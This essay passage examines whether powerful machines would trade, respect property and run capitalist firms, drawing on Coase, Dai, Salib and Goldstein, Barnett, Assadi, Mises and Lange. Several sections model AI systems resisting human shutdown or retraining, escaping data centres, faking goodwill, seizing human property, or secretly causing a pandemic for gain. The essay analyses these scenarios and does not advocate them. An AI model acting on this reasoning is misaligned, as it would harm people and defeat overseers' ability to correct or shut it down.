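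The economist Robin Hanson argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the law that kept peace among the robots also covered people. Dai later replied in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that machines with merged aims would need no law among themselves. He added that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably could not merge with one that doesn't. Human control might therefore keep some machines separate, although Dai expects this to make them less competitive.

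### Where a firm ends

A single company could also come to run the economy by growing. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. Inside a firm, a worker moves between departments because a manager says so, not because relative prices changed. Planning of this kind is common. Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars looking through a telescope that showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines, and seeing mostly green.

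Coase answers that using prices has a cost. Someone has to find out what the prices are and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is especially useful over long periods, when the buyer of a service can't say in advance exactly what it will need.

Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't do all production. As a firm grows, each extra transaction may become harder to organise, and managers may make more mistakes about where resources are worth most. Some workers or suppliers may also demand more money from a large firm because they prefer the advantages of a small one. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or leaving it to another firm. Coase expected internal costs to rise as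 a firm's transactions became more spread out and varied, and as prices became more likely to change.

To put the rule into numbers, suppose the nth transaction costs a × n to organise inside the firm, and any transaction costs m on the market. The firm stops growing at

n* = m/a

| | Market cost, m | Internal cost factor, a | Transactions inside the firm, n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 0.10 | 100 |
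| AI cuts both by 90% | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| AI cuts internal costs by 90% and market costs by half | 5 | 0.01 | 500 |
| AI cuts market costs by 90% and internal costs by half | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |

If internal costs and market costs fall in the same proportion, the firm stays the same size, no matter how far they fall. In this model, one firm takes over the whole economy only if internal costs fall much faster.

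### One AGI running everything

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) gives a reason to expect one trader rather than many. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Dai argues that companies stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved, and that many of these costs come from differences in values. Employees pursue their own ends and withhold information, so the company has to pay for monitoring. If every worker were an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, almost all of these costs would disappear. Considering output alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything.

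Some of the savings come from honest reporting, since copies with the same aim have no reason to deceive one another. A monopolist, by contrast, can't rely on buyers to reveal how much they would pay, so it sets a price that is too high for some of them, which prevents sales that would have benefited both sides.

Mergers between monopolies would bring further gains. Suppose one company has a monopoly on batteries and another on robots. A battery costs 20 to make, each robot needs one battery and has no other costs, and customers buy 100 − P robots at a price of P. If the companies are separate, the battery maker earns most by charging 60 per battery. The robot maker then charges 80 per robot and sells 20, and together they make a profit of 1,200. A single owner would supply the batteries at cost, sell 40 robots at 60 and make 1,600. Companies can already merge in this way, but Dai thinks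 that internal coordination costs limit how much they can do so.

Dai's argument is stronger than the one from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whose managers still needed an income of their own as a reason to invest. But it depends on the copies continuing to share an aim. A copy that runs a mine for ten years will learn different things from one that designs chips, and this could change its aims as well as its skills. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 0.1% chance of drifting each year, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one drifting in any year. The firm could probably police a single dissenter, and drifted copies would become new traders only if they could also hold on to resources. The firm could reset every copy to a master version, but that would also erase what each had learned locally. Dai thinks AGI copies could probably specialise and still keep the same values.

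Distance alone doesn't create a market either. A copy that can't wait for instructions, like the rover on Mars, can still pursue the common aim. Distance mainly makes drift harder to notice and correct. The nearest star beyond the sun is about four light years away, so headquarters would wait more than eight years for an answer from a copy there. Bostrom accepts that the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

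The AI researcher Rohin Shah found Dai's argument compelling for AGIs that do what their owners intend, but he thought some coordination problems would remain even if the AGIs shared an aim. In his experience, large companies were hard to coordinate because their plans were too large and complex to understand easily. Dai replied that one AGI could run its divisions much like separate companies, an arrangement he takes from Hanson, and step in only where coordination brought a clear gain. This would limit how much each division had to know about the others.

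Shah and Dai also disagree about politics. Dai expects some countries to foresee the advantage, put all their productive resources under one AGI and outcompete countries that don't. Shah thinks existing laws would stop companies from becoming that large, so governments are more likely to do this. He also doubts that competition between countries works like competition between companies, because an inefficient country doesn't go bankrupt and disappear. Dai answers that it would still fall behind in resources and influence. He quotes Carl Shulman, who argues in a paper on computer emulations of human brains that if economies doubled within weeks, a growth advantage could quickly give one nation most of the world's economic and military power.

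Dai acknowledges that this kind of forecast has been wrong before. Many Western intellectuals once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets, and Dai calls this "a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future".

### Whether a planner needs an outside test

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* describes in more detail how a giant automated firm might work. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. A central version would keep absorbing what the copies learn. Patel, who is 25% sure his account is roughly right, expects firms to become much larger, but he doesn't think a single "gigafirm" is inevitable. Following Branwen, he argues that any internal planning system needs an outside measure of success, which profit and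 loss supply in a market economy.

Branwen describes two levels of learning. At the inner level, a company learns quickly from detailed signals such as its number of daily users, but these may be poor guides to whether it is succeeding. At the outer level, the company either survives or goes bankrupt. Learning from bankruptcy is slow and expensive, since it is a single outcome of perhaps billions of decisions and doesn't show which of them were wrong. But it doesn't depend on the company's beliefs, so a company that has misled itself about the value of its products will still run out of money.

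But the outside test doesn't have to be a market, and several of Branwen's examples don't involve one. In one example, DeepMind researchers trained 30 agents to play capture-the-flag in a video game. Each agent learned quickly from the points it earned during a match, but an agent could collect many points and still lose. After each set of matches, a second process selected agents by whether they had won, and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. Branwen also treats pain as an outside test, since it forces a person to take account of damage to the body even when they would otherwise ignore it in their plans.

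A planner with a measurable goal could judge its results directly against that goal. A machine that wanted theorems could count the proofs that passed an independent checker, and one that wanted energy could read its meters. It would have to stop its own subsystems from tampering with the checker or the meters, but that wouldn't require customers or profits.

Profit is more useful when a planner is supposed to serve others. Customers can refuse to buy, and they judge a product by aims that the planner may not be able to measure. But profit can still mislead. Branwen observes that large companies may survive on inertia, monopoly or favourable regulation long after they have stopped doing well.

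A test also needs better alternatives to replace whatever fails. When Dai suggested running divisions like separate companies, Shah objected that they would no longer face outside competitors and would all survive or fail together. Dai replied that each division could keep its own profit-and-loss accounts and that the AGI could close those that did badly. Shah accepted this, but said he had been imagining each division as a monopoly in its field, which would leave the AGI with no replacement for a division it closed. The AGI could avoid this problem by running several rival divisions in each field, though they would duplicate some work.

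The central planner itself would be harder to replace. Bostrom notes that if one country adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and better ideas may arrive from abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. It could run experiments inside its own territory, as Bostrom suggests a good one might, but it would also choose the experiments and judge the results. The only independent test left would be whether it survived, and it couldn't recover from failing that. This is a good reason to want several independent firms, but a machine able to take over might still accept the risk.

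### Cheaper deals between firms

AI could also make it cheaper for firms to deal with one another. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. An agent could ask many suppliers for quotes at once and keep negotiations open for months, because it needs only computing power to do so. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make for themselves and what they buy. By Coase's reasoning, lower costs of buying from other firms would, on their own, favour smaller firms and more trade.

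The agents in the chapter act for people and companies whose aims are already separate, and the chapter does not discuss superintelligence. It is therefore a better guide to how much trade between separate owners would cost than to whether there would still be separate owners.

Some trading costs could also rise. If every job seeker has an agent that writes tailored applications, employers may receive too many to sort through. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare, and one party may pose as many. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to remove most price differences by making searching easier, but this largely did not happen.

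The cited evidence from 2025 concerns individual steps in a transaction. Jabarian and Henkel found that job seekers could have better outcomes when an AI interviewed them, while Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton found that algorithmic help with résumés increased hiring. But a company can use cheaper search and screening to hire employees as easily as to find contractors, so these results don't show whether firms will grow or shrink. The 2026 experiments by Gemp and colleagues did compare a market with a central controller, but only within one software system, so they didn't test the effect on firm size.

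Which cost falls faster probably depends on what machines can verify. AI can make it cheaper to find partners and draft terms whether or not the two sides share an aim. A shared aim also removes the costs of lying and cheating, but only inside the firm. This favours Dai's giant firm as long as its copies share an aim. If machines could also verify strangers' promises, separate firms would get many of the same savings while keeping their own property. The giant firm would also face the mistakes and complexity that Coase expected to increase with size.

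The result might be a few enormous firms, with some trade between them and little inside each. That would satisfy premise 3 but weaken premise 2, because each of two or three traders could move the price by misstating its needs, as in the compute example. A firm that controlled half the economy could also take the other half instead of trading for it.

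## Whether powerful machines would respect property

Trade depends on ownership. A machine will buy a battery only if taking it would be no easier and the machine expects to keep it afterwards. The fourth premise is that machines gain more from trade than from seizure, and so would respect ownership.

Most economic models can't test whether powerful machines would respect property because they assume that property is secure. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit criticised this habit in February 2026. He pointed out that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company, and that enforcing it takes force, monitoring and the will to act. He cited totalitarian and colonial regimes as evidence that private property depends on power. An economist who assumes that property will stay secure in a machine-dominated economy is therefore also assuming something about who will govern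 it.

### When seizure pays

Suppose machines A and B hold 50 units of resources each. A fight would destroy 30% of the total, and the winner would take the remaining 70 units. A would expect to gain from attacking only if its chance of winning were above about 71%. With a 60% chance, it would expect to end up with 42 units on average, fewer than the 50 it already has, so it would leave B alone. With a 90% chance, it would expect 63, so it would attack unless B gave something up.

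B has good reason to do so, because with a 10% chance of winning it can expect only 7 units from a fight. It would therefore accept any split that left A with 93 or less, and A would accept any split that gave it 63 or more. Both machines prefer every split between those limits to a war, so they can avoid one even though the old division of property does not last. B might pay tribute or sell its mine for almost nothing.

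The gap between 63 and 93 is the 30 units that a fight would destroy. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon used this kind of reasoning to argue that rational opponents normally have some bargain that both prefer to war, so wars between them come from failing to reach or keep one.

The value of an attack depends heavily on how much it destroys:

| A's chance of winning | Value of attack if it destroys 30% | Value of attack if it destroys 5% |
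|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 57 |
| 75% | 52.5 | 71 |
| 90% | 63 | 85.5 |

A war with missiles might wreck the chip factories that both machines want. A machine that took over its rival's computers through a software flaw might damage almost nothing, in which case even a 60% chance of winning would make the attack worthwhile.

Trade has the opposite effect. Suppose A expects future trade with B to bring in another 15 units, and a war would end that trade. Even with a 90% chance of winning, A then expects 63 units from war and 65 from peace, so it keeps the peace at the old split. This requires B to have something to sell that A couldn't produce for itself with B's captured equipment.

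The machines might also misjudge their chances. If each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects 52.5 units from a fight and prefers that to the 50 it holds. They could avoid this by comparing their strengths, but a machine that shows a rival how its defences work may make those defences easier to beat. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, lists this problem as one of two main obstacles to bargains between fully rational parties. The other is the difficulty of making promises binding.

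### When power is shifting

Now suppose that A and B are evenly matched, but A is building a data centre that will raise its chance of winning to 95% next year. A could then expect 66.5 units from an attack, so B could keep at most 33.5. An attack today would give B an even chance of winning 70 units, which is worth 35. Unless B greatly values what it can do with its 50 units in the meantime, it does better to attack now, even though A has done nothing hostile.

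A would promise to leave B with 40 units next year. That would suit both machines, and A would have 60 units instead of the 35 it can expect from a war today. But next year A could get more by attacking, so B has no reason to believe the promise. This is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides want today fails because one of them could later profit by breaking it.

In the example, the problem arises because A's expected winnings rise by 31.5 units in a year, which is more than the 30 that a war would destroy. If A's chance of winning rose only to 80%, B could still hope to keep up to 44 units, so it would have a reason to wait. Rapid growth therefore makes property less secure, because one machine's odds could fall from even to almost nothing before the two had finished negotiating.

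*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people. If people expect AI systems to become strong enough to overpower them, they have a reason to shut the systems down while they still can, even if they have promised to respect the systems' rights. The systems can foresee this, so they have less reason to trust the promise.

### Whether machines could bind themselves

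Machines might be able to make promises that people can't. One machine, A, could show another, B, its source code and let B check that the program will never attack. B would have to be sure that the program does what A claims, that A is really running it, and that A has no other copy elsewhere. Checking what the program does is already difficult because today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which Assadi notes are opaque even to themselves. He thinks that sharing their weights (the numbers that determine how a network behaves) would not remove every barrier to cooperation.

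Automatic enforcement doesn't require B to understand A's mind. The two machines could build what Assadi calls a treaty bot, an AI system designed jointly by the parties to an agreement to enforce it. Suppose A promises to leave B with 40 units and puts 10 of its own 60 units under the bot's control. If A attacks, the bot destroys those 10 units. A war would then leave 60 units instead of 70, and A's 95% chance of winning them would be worth 57 units on average, so A does better by keeping its promise and holding 60.

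But one party could hide a back door in the bot while helping to build it, and a less sophisticated party might not be able to find it. The bot would also have to withstand A at its strongest. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that the parties to a contract can't credibly promise not to capture or destroy the court that enforces it. A treaty bot that could hold out against every machine would have roughly the powers of a singleton, and all property would depend on how the bot used those powers.

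Software can transfer a digital payment as soon as a condition is met, but it can't hand over physical property such as a mine. Machines could get around some of this difficulty by dividing a large deal into small ones. If a buyer pays for each battery on delivery, a buyer that cheats gains one battery and loses the rest of the trade.

Assadi expects machines to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. If they could make perfectly binding commitments, they might merge their goals, and would then have little use for property among themselves.

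### Agents with goals of their own

A machine could benefit from keeping the law even if it didn't share human values. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that AI agents whose goals differ from ours would want autonomy to pursue those goals. They might copy themselves out of the data centres that confine them, or ask people for legal freedoms, such as the right to own property and make contracts.

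Barnett thinks the great majority of such agents would trade and follow the law rather than steal if the law gave them a worthwhile place. His example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it stole them, people might switch it off, and it would get no more. If it can own property, it can earn money and buy them openly.

Barnett makes an exception for agents whose ultimate goal is to steal or otherwise violate property rules, since property rights would not stop them. He expects such agents to make up a small part of all possible ones. He also argues that people have no inborn attachment to contract law or financial institutions but adopted them because they worked, and that machines with similar problems would have the same reason to adopt them.

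An agent can have a reason to steal even if it doesn't value theft itself. One critic gave Barnett the example of an AI that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, the gamble would increase its wealth by 20% on average. Barnett's general answer is that societies change their rules when cheating becomes advantageous, as schools might respond to AI-written homework by requiring supervised work. In the critic's example, raising the chance of detection above 50% would make the AI lose wealth on average. But this requires somebody who can catch and punish the AI, which is harder to assume once AI systems are much more capable than people.

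### Granting AI systems the right to own and contract

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AI systems the right to hold property, make contracts and sue for damages. They focus on systems of "moderate power", which might defeat humanity but can't be sure of doing so. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer has a reason to delete or retrain it, and the system has a reason to resist.

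Their model treats AI systems and people as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone:

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked.

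A law that only stopped people from deleting AI systems would be fragile, because people could still make the systems work for them. An obedient system would have to get more than the 1,000 it could win by fighting, and people would have to keep more than the 3,000 they would have if they left the systems alone. If people could get 5,000 from a system that didn't resist, they could give the system 1,500 and satisfy both conditions. If they could get only 3,999, no transfer would work.

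A contract not to fight wouldn't help either, because after a successful attack there might be no court left and nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on ordinary contracts that are small enough for a court to enforce, such as one in which an AI supplies a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained 5,001, which is more than it would from a surprise attack.

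That total leaves out discounting, the practice of giving later gains less weight. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. This is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange counts for a fraction δ of the one before, endless trade is worth

3/(1 − δ)

Endless trade is worth more than the 5,000 gained from a surprise attack only if δ is above 0.9994. Even a 0.1% chance in each round that trade will end for good reduces its value to 3,000. Larger or growing exchanges would make peace easier to sustain. But captured power plants would keep producing, so the attacker's prize could exceed the fixed 5,000 in the model.

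Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side still has to trust the other, since the best response to an expected attack is to attack. If trade is worth 6,000, a side should trade only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below 50%. If trade is worth 5,100, that chance must be below about 9%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant these rights while AI systems are still weak, to show by giving something up that they intend to cooperate.

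*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models one AGI and the human authorities and, like Shulman, finds that avoiding conflict requires cooperation to be worth more to the AGI than confrontation. Otherwise, the only equilibrium is for people to try to shut the AGI down and for the AGI to fight.

*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a bolder proposal, which is to give AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computing resources they need to exist. It claims that incentives would make even a superintelligence that was faking its goodwill keep this bargain. The seizure example suggests that these incentives would fail if the machine were almost certain to win a fight, unless people could offer it a great deal in trade or make the fight very destructive.

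Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on what people can offer, which is also its weak point. They accept that these rights will not protect people once human labour has no value to AI systems and any useful exchange of resources is complete. They think this could take a long time, even if machines are better at every task. For example, an AI searching for prime numbers might be short of chips, so it might hire people to maintain its servers and keep all its chips for the search. But if it were short of energy, it would have a reason to do the work itself and seize the energy that people live on.

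Kulveit objects that a machine can run another copy of itself instead of giving up one task to do another, so human wages can't stay above what that copy costs. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that machines can copy themselves, which is why they treat chips or energy, rather than time, as the scarce input. Their argument therefore weakens as machines learn to build chips cheaply.

### Whether the rule would cover people

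Machines might respect one another's property and still take what people own. Participants in a LessWrong discussion under a post by a user called Roko argued both sides of this question. One imagined eight billion people who do no useful work living among eight trillion AI systems that do all of it. The systems could vote for a tax on land, or even on atoms, that people could not afford. A flat has room for several hundred server racks, so a tax based on what the space could earn might far exceed what its owner could pay.

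The reply was that others could then do the same to the machines that had voted for the tax. On this view, firm property rights are stable when nobody knows who will be powerful in the future, and when owners either dislike risk or gain from investment, trade and specialisation. The critic asked how much risk aversion and specialisation this would require.

A simple calculation gives part of the answer. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth, and machines take it and divide it in proportion to what they already own. Each machine's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − h). Suppose also that this sets a precedent, which creates a chance q that the machine will later lose everything. If the seizure does no other damage, it raises the machine's expected wealth only if

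(1 − q)/(1 − h) > 1, or q < h

If people own half of all wealth, a machine that seizes it gains on average even with a 40% chance of having its own wealth seized next. If people own 3%, as in one of azsantosk's examples, the machine loses on average when that risk is above 3%. A smaller risk would deter a machine that dislikes risk. By this reasoning, people have the most to fear if machines become able to seize human wealth while people still own much of it. Barnett reaches a similar conclusion by comparing people in a machine economy to hunter-gatherers today, who are easy to harm but rarely in anyone's way.

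The reply in the exchange is less convincing for taxes. A land tax can treat every owner alike and still ruin only those who earn little from their land. A machine that fills its land with servers can pay the tax, so the precedent doesn't threaten it much. Another participant suggested that people could pay from returns on shares, but that wouldn't help someone who owned only a home.

The critic also compared people to pensioners. Young voters could take old people's savings but don't, because they expect to grow old themselves, they care about their parents, and they would find the seizure hard to organise. The critic thought that only the difficulty of organising might apply to machines, and that they would soon overcome it. Barnett thinks the first reason could apply too, because today's AI systems may be outclassed by later ones and so might want a norm that protects less capable agents.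 A machine that can keep upgrading itself would not have this reason for restraint, because it would not expect to become obsolete.

Bargaining also guarantees little to a weak owner. If A is certain to win in the seizure example, the possible bargains leave B with between 0 and 30 units. If the fight would also destroy nothing, B gets nothing. One of Barnett's critics similarly argues that, among people, the negotiated alternative to war may simply be extortion.

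People could improve their position by making a war more destructive. If a fight would destroy half of all resources instead of 30%, A's 90% chance of winning would be worth 45, less than the 50 it already has. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might harm machines far more than people. The system would be useful only if machines couldn't disable it first.

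### Whether machines could exclude only humans

If machines seized people's property, the risk that some machines would lose theirs next depends on whether the seizures could be reliably limited to people. Guive Assadi argues that this would be difficult. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of non-federal property, since they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks affection for Alaskans is part of the reason, but the main one is that a total seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. In AXRP's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues for giving AI systems property so that they come to depend on the same system as people.

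Assadi sees secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to do so. In one alternative he considers, a single superintelligence owns everything and has nobody to coordinate with. He personally estimates a 5–10% chance of the runaway software progress that could produce this. In another, only agents with superhuman skill at coordination own property. But skill comes in degrees, so any agent near the cut-off would have reason to fear that the cut-off might move.

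The third alternative is property for AI systems only. The line between AI systems and people is much clearer, and a machine can't cross it by becoming obsolete. Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and that coalitions might include both people and machines. Alaska is a poor guide here because Alaskans differ from other Americans mainly in where they live, so people in any other state can easily imagine being the next target.

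Other historical cases suggest that the damage from seizing property depends on how separate the victims are from everyone else. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned crops and banned private trade, and economic activity collapsed. But they attacked property in general, so their case is weak evidence about a seizure limited to one group. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants could not recover their loans when the Inquisition jailed a debtor, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. The damage spread because the victims owed money to people outside the group and were hard to tell apart from other merchants.

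American slavery is the clearest evidence against Assadi. For more than two centuries, colonies and states treated enslaved Africans as property, while property generally remained secure among white owners. Assadi argues that removing the Cherokees harmed the United States because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers. But that loss of trust was among the victims' neighbours, and settlers continued to buy and sell land. He considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a total seizure that benefited those who carried it out. The colonists there found no authorities to negotiate with, and the two societies had previously had little to do with each other.

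Denying property rights only to humans would therefore be more stable if people and machines had few dealings. Assadi expects seizure to be more likely if a powerful society of AI systems appears suddenly than if many kinds of AI gradually join organisations that also include people. Suppose people and machines own shares in the same power company. If the company cancels the people's shares, its machine shareholders learn that being listed in the share register isn't enough to protect an owner. But machines could gradually buy people out or move their own assets into separate companies, so the protection people get from shared ownership might not last.

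People could also be less safe if machines were better able to commit to agreements. Assadi's argument works if machines predict one another's behaviour from past conduct, because a machine that has robbed people then seems more likely to rob its partners. If machines could inspect one another's code or rely on treaty bots, they could agree to take human property and bind themselves not to rob one another. Each machine's risk of being robbed next would fall towards zero, so even a small human share of property would be worth taking. To be protected, people would need to be parties to those agreements, but they would probably be the least able to check a treaty bot for back doors.

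## Whether markets would bring capitalist ownership

Machines could respect one another's property without being capitalists. For example, they might hold all power stations and chip factories in common and privately own only what those produce. So the case for trade doesn't establish the fifth premise, that private parties hold the productive assets and reinvest the profit. One well-known attempt to connect the two is the argument that nobody can put a sensible price on capital unless private owners buy and sell it.

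### Mises on the price of capital goods

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises accepted that a socialist economy could have a market in consumer goods. A teetotaller could swap his ration of beer for something else, and people could use money to make such swaps easier. But the community would own all production goods and never sell them, so they would have no money prices.

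Mises gives the example of a new railway, which would make transport cheaper but take labour, iron, coal and machines to build. Without prices, planners can't add these up or compare the total with the savings. A farmer choosing between raising livestock and hunting can manage without such calculations because few steps separate the work from the food. In a modern economy, most factories make things that other factories use, so planners could see the final output but not whether a different method would have used fewer resources.

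Mises thought internal prices would not solve this problem. He pointed out that the branches of a large firm can keep separate accounts only because outside markets supply the prices. The company that charges its research teams for chip time can find a price that clears the queue, but it relies on prices in the chip market to decide whether to buy more chips. If one owner held everything, there would be no chip market. Mises also considered letting a coal syndicate charge an iron syndicate for coal. He argued that a real price could form only if each syndicate owned its means of production, and that this would be a kind of capitalism run by workers.

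If Mises is right, machines can use capital well only by letting private parties own it, and premise 5 follows from premise 2.

### Lange's public board

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936–37 that "price" has two meanings. It can mean the rate at which two goods exchange on a market, or more generally the terms on which someone can have one thing instead of another (Cottrell and Cockshott, *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, 1993). Lange thought planners needed only prices in the more general sense.

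In Oskar Lange's scheme, a public board sets an accounting price for every means of production. Managers must treat these prices as fixed, choose the method with the lowest average cost, and expand output until the cost of making one more unit equals its price. According to *Oskar Lange's Economics and the Socialist Economy* (Gomes, 2022), the board can then spot pricing mistakes by watching stocks of goods. It raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything that piles up.

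Suppose the railway needs 100 tonnes of steel and 50 days of robot work, and would save energy that the board prices at 400. If steel costs 2 a tonne and robot work costs 3 a day, the railway costs 350 and the manager builds it. If too many managers want steel and the board raises the price of steel to 3, the railway costs 450 and the manager drops the plan. The steel goes to projects that save more, even though the board owns all of it.

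This shows that prices for capital goods don't logically require private owners, but not that the board could find good prices in time. While it is still adjusting them, managers may ask for more steel than exists, and Cottrell and Cockshott doubt that Lange's system could handle this without disrupting downstream supplies. In a real market, the steel would go to whoever paid most.

Lange later thought that computers had removed the difficulty. In a 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*, he claimed that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and called the market a computing device of the pre-electronic age. He also conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joked that even with computers, planners would need 30,000 years to finish a complete and checked plan for a single year, according to the foreword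 to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay.

Faster machines would help with Fedorenko's problem, but less with the one that Mises's later defenders stress, which is that technology and wants keep changing, so nobody knows in advance which equations to solve. Lange never revised his original study to deal with such objections. Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, reports that Lange promised in 1940 to reply that autumn to a sharp rejoinder from Hayek, but took about 25 years. Kowalik thinks the most likely reason is that Lange had moved towards favouring a mix of public and private ownership with a full market.

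But Lange also had a point against Mises. Today's prices reflect today's conditions, which a large investment changes. His example is the television industry, which created the demand for television sets. He therefore wanted planners to choose an aim, such as the fastest growth of national income, and calculate future shadow prices from it. If he is right, private owners also lack the prices they need for long-term investment and have to guess.

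### When the managers are machines

Mises also argued that a public manager would lack a private manager's interest in the firm's success. A private manager often owns shares in the company, hopes to own more, and may pass on some influence to his heirs. Mises thought a bonus couldn't replace this interest.

This argument is much weaker for machines. A designer might build a manager whose only aim was to follow Lange's rules, with no heirs and no wish for shares. Hayek objected that Lange would need many controllers to verify managers' calculations and work out whether another method would have cost less. With machine managers, the board could check the work with little effort by running a second copy on the same data and comparing the results. *Between Anti-Bureaucratism and Technocratic Democratisation* (Lampa, 2022) argues that Lange wanted rules from economic theory to constrain socialist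 officials. Such rules might be easier to build into a machine than to impose on a person.

Managers that people or other machines can design and inspect therefore strengthen Lange's case more than Mises's, provided that the designs work, which developers of neural networks can't yet guarantee. A manager that only appeared to follow the rules could mislead the board for years. Better inspection would also help private owners, who have to supervise their managers too, so it would remove a handicap of public ownership without giving it an advantage.

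Lange's rules also don't cover inventing a new method or closing an industry. Mises thought that capitalists and speculators, not salaried managers, moved capital from one line of business to another, and that they did it well because their own property was at stake. Cottrell and Cockshott reply that a socialist economy could set aside an innovation budget for experiments. Two or more agencies would distribute it, so that people could take an idea rejected by one agency to another.

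Suppose a board of this kind gives 100 machine managers a budget each and enlarges the budgets of those whose projects succeed. The capital is still common property if the board can take it back at any time, but the managers are effectively private owners if they can keep it, refuse instructions and sell what they have built. Cases in between are harder to classify. A manager may need ten years to finish a project, so the board would have to promise not to interfere, and a board that made many such promises would have given up much of its control.

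Machines with separate aims would have a more direct reason to want private capital than the one Mises gives. The board in Lange's scheme needs a scale of preferences before it can set any prices. If machine A wants theorems and machine B wants star maps, they have to agree on how many chips should go into telescopes, and the loser has to accept the result. If each owns its own chips, they don't need to agree. This argument is about control, so it holds even if the board can calculate perfectly, but it no longer applies if the machines merge their goals.

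### Worker, tool and owner at once

A machine could be a worker, an owner and somebody's tool at once, whereas a person in a capitalist economy can legally be only the first two. A delivery robot might belong to a power company, own shares in a mine and hire a program to plan its routes. Whether such an arrangement is capitalist depends on who owns the hardware and whether some participants hire others, assuming that the owners produce for profit and reinvest it.

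| Arrangement | Who owns the capital | Does anyone hire? | Capitalist practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine uses only machines that it owns | The owning machine | No | In part |
| A machine rents other machines from their owner | Both machines | Yes | Yes |
| Machines own themselves and their hardware, and sell what they make | Each machine | No | In part |
| Machines own themselves but not their hardware, and rent out their work | The machines with hardware | Yes | Yes |
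| Copies share one account and trade with outsiders | The copies as one party | Only if they hire outsiders | As a single firm |
| Copies share one account and run the whole economy | One party | No | No |

A machine that owns a thousand mining robots is more like a farmer with a thousand tractors than an employer. If the robots have aims of their own, it is closer to a slaveholder. In either case, it pays for their upkeep but not for their work. If it instead rents robots from another owner, it is hiring them, and that owner earns an income from capital.

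Self-ownership by itself doesn't make a machine well off. Suppose an hour of a program's work is worth 50 to a factory, and the compute needed to run it rents for 5. If only one program can do the work and it can run only once, it may be able to charge nearly 50. If anyone can run an equally good program, competition pushes the price towards 5, all of which goes to the owner of the compute. The program is then legally free but earns only enough to cover the cost of running it. This is the arrangement that most resembles wage labour as Marx described it, because the worker owns its ability to work but not the equipment it needs.

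Copies that share an account don't hire one another, even if they keep records of who did what. They can still act as a capitalist firm towards everyone else by selling at a profit and hiring outsiders. Once there is nobody else, they have no one to sell to or hire.

### Where the income goes

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if compute could do all economically valuable work. He assumes that compute keeps growing without limit and that each kind of work takes a fixed amount of it. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not have to. Producing energy might be a bottleneck, while live performance might be supplementary.

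The economy eventually automates all the bottlenecks, even though comparative advantage suggests that people and machines could each specialise. If people alone did some essential task, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, so adding compute to that task would become more and more valuable. In the end, machines would do it too, perhaps alongside people.

If all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

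Y = A(Q + C)

where Q is the economy's compute, C is the compute it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. A worker whose work would take c units to replace earns Ac. Paying more would make no sense, because an employer could use compute instead. Some people may keep supplementary work entirely to themselves, but only because they earn less than the compute that would replace them.

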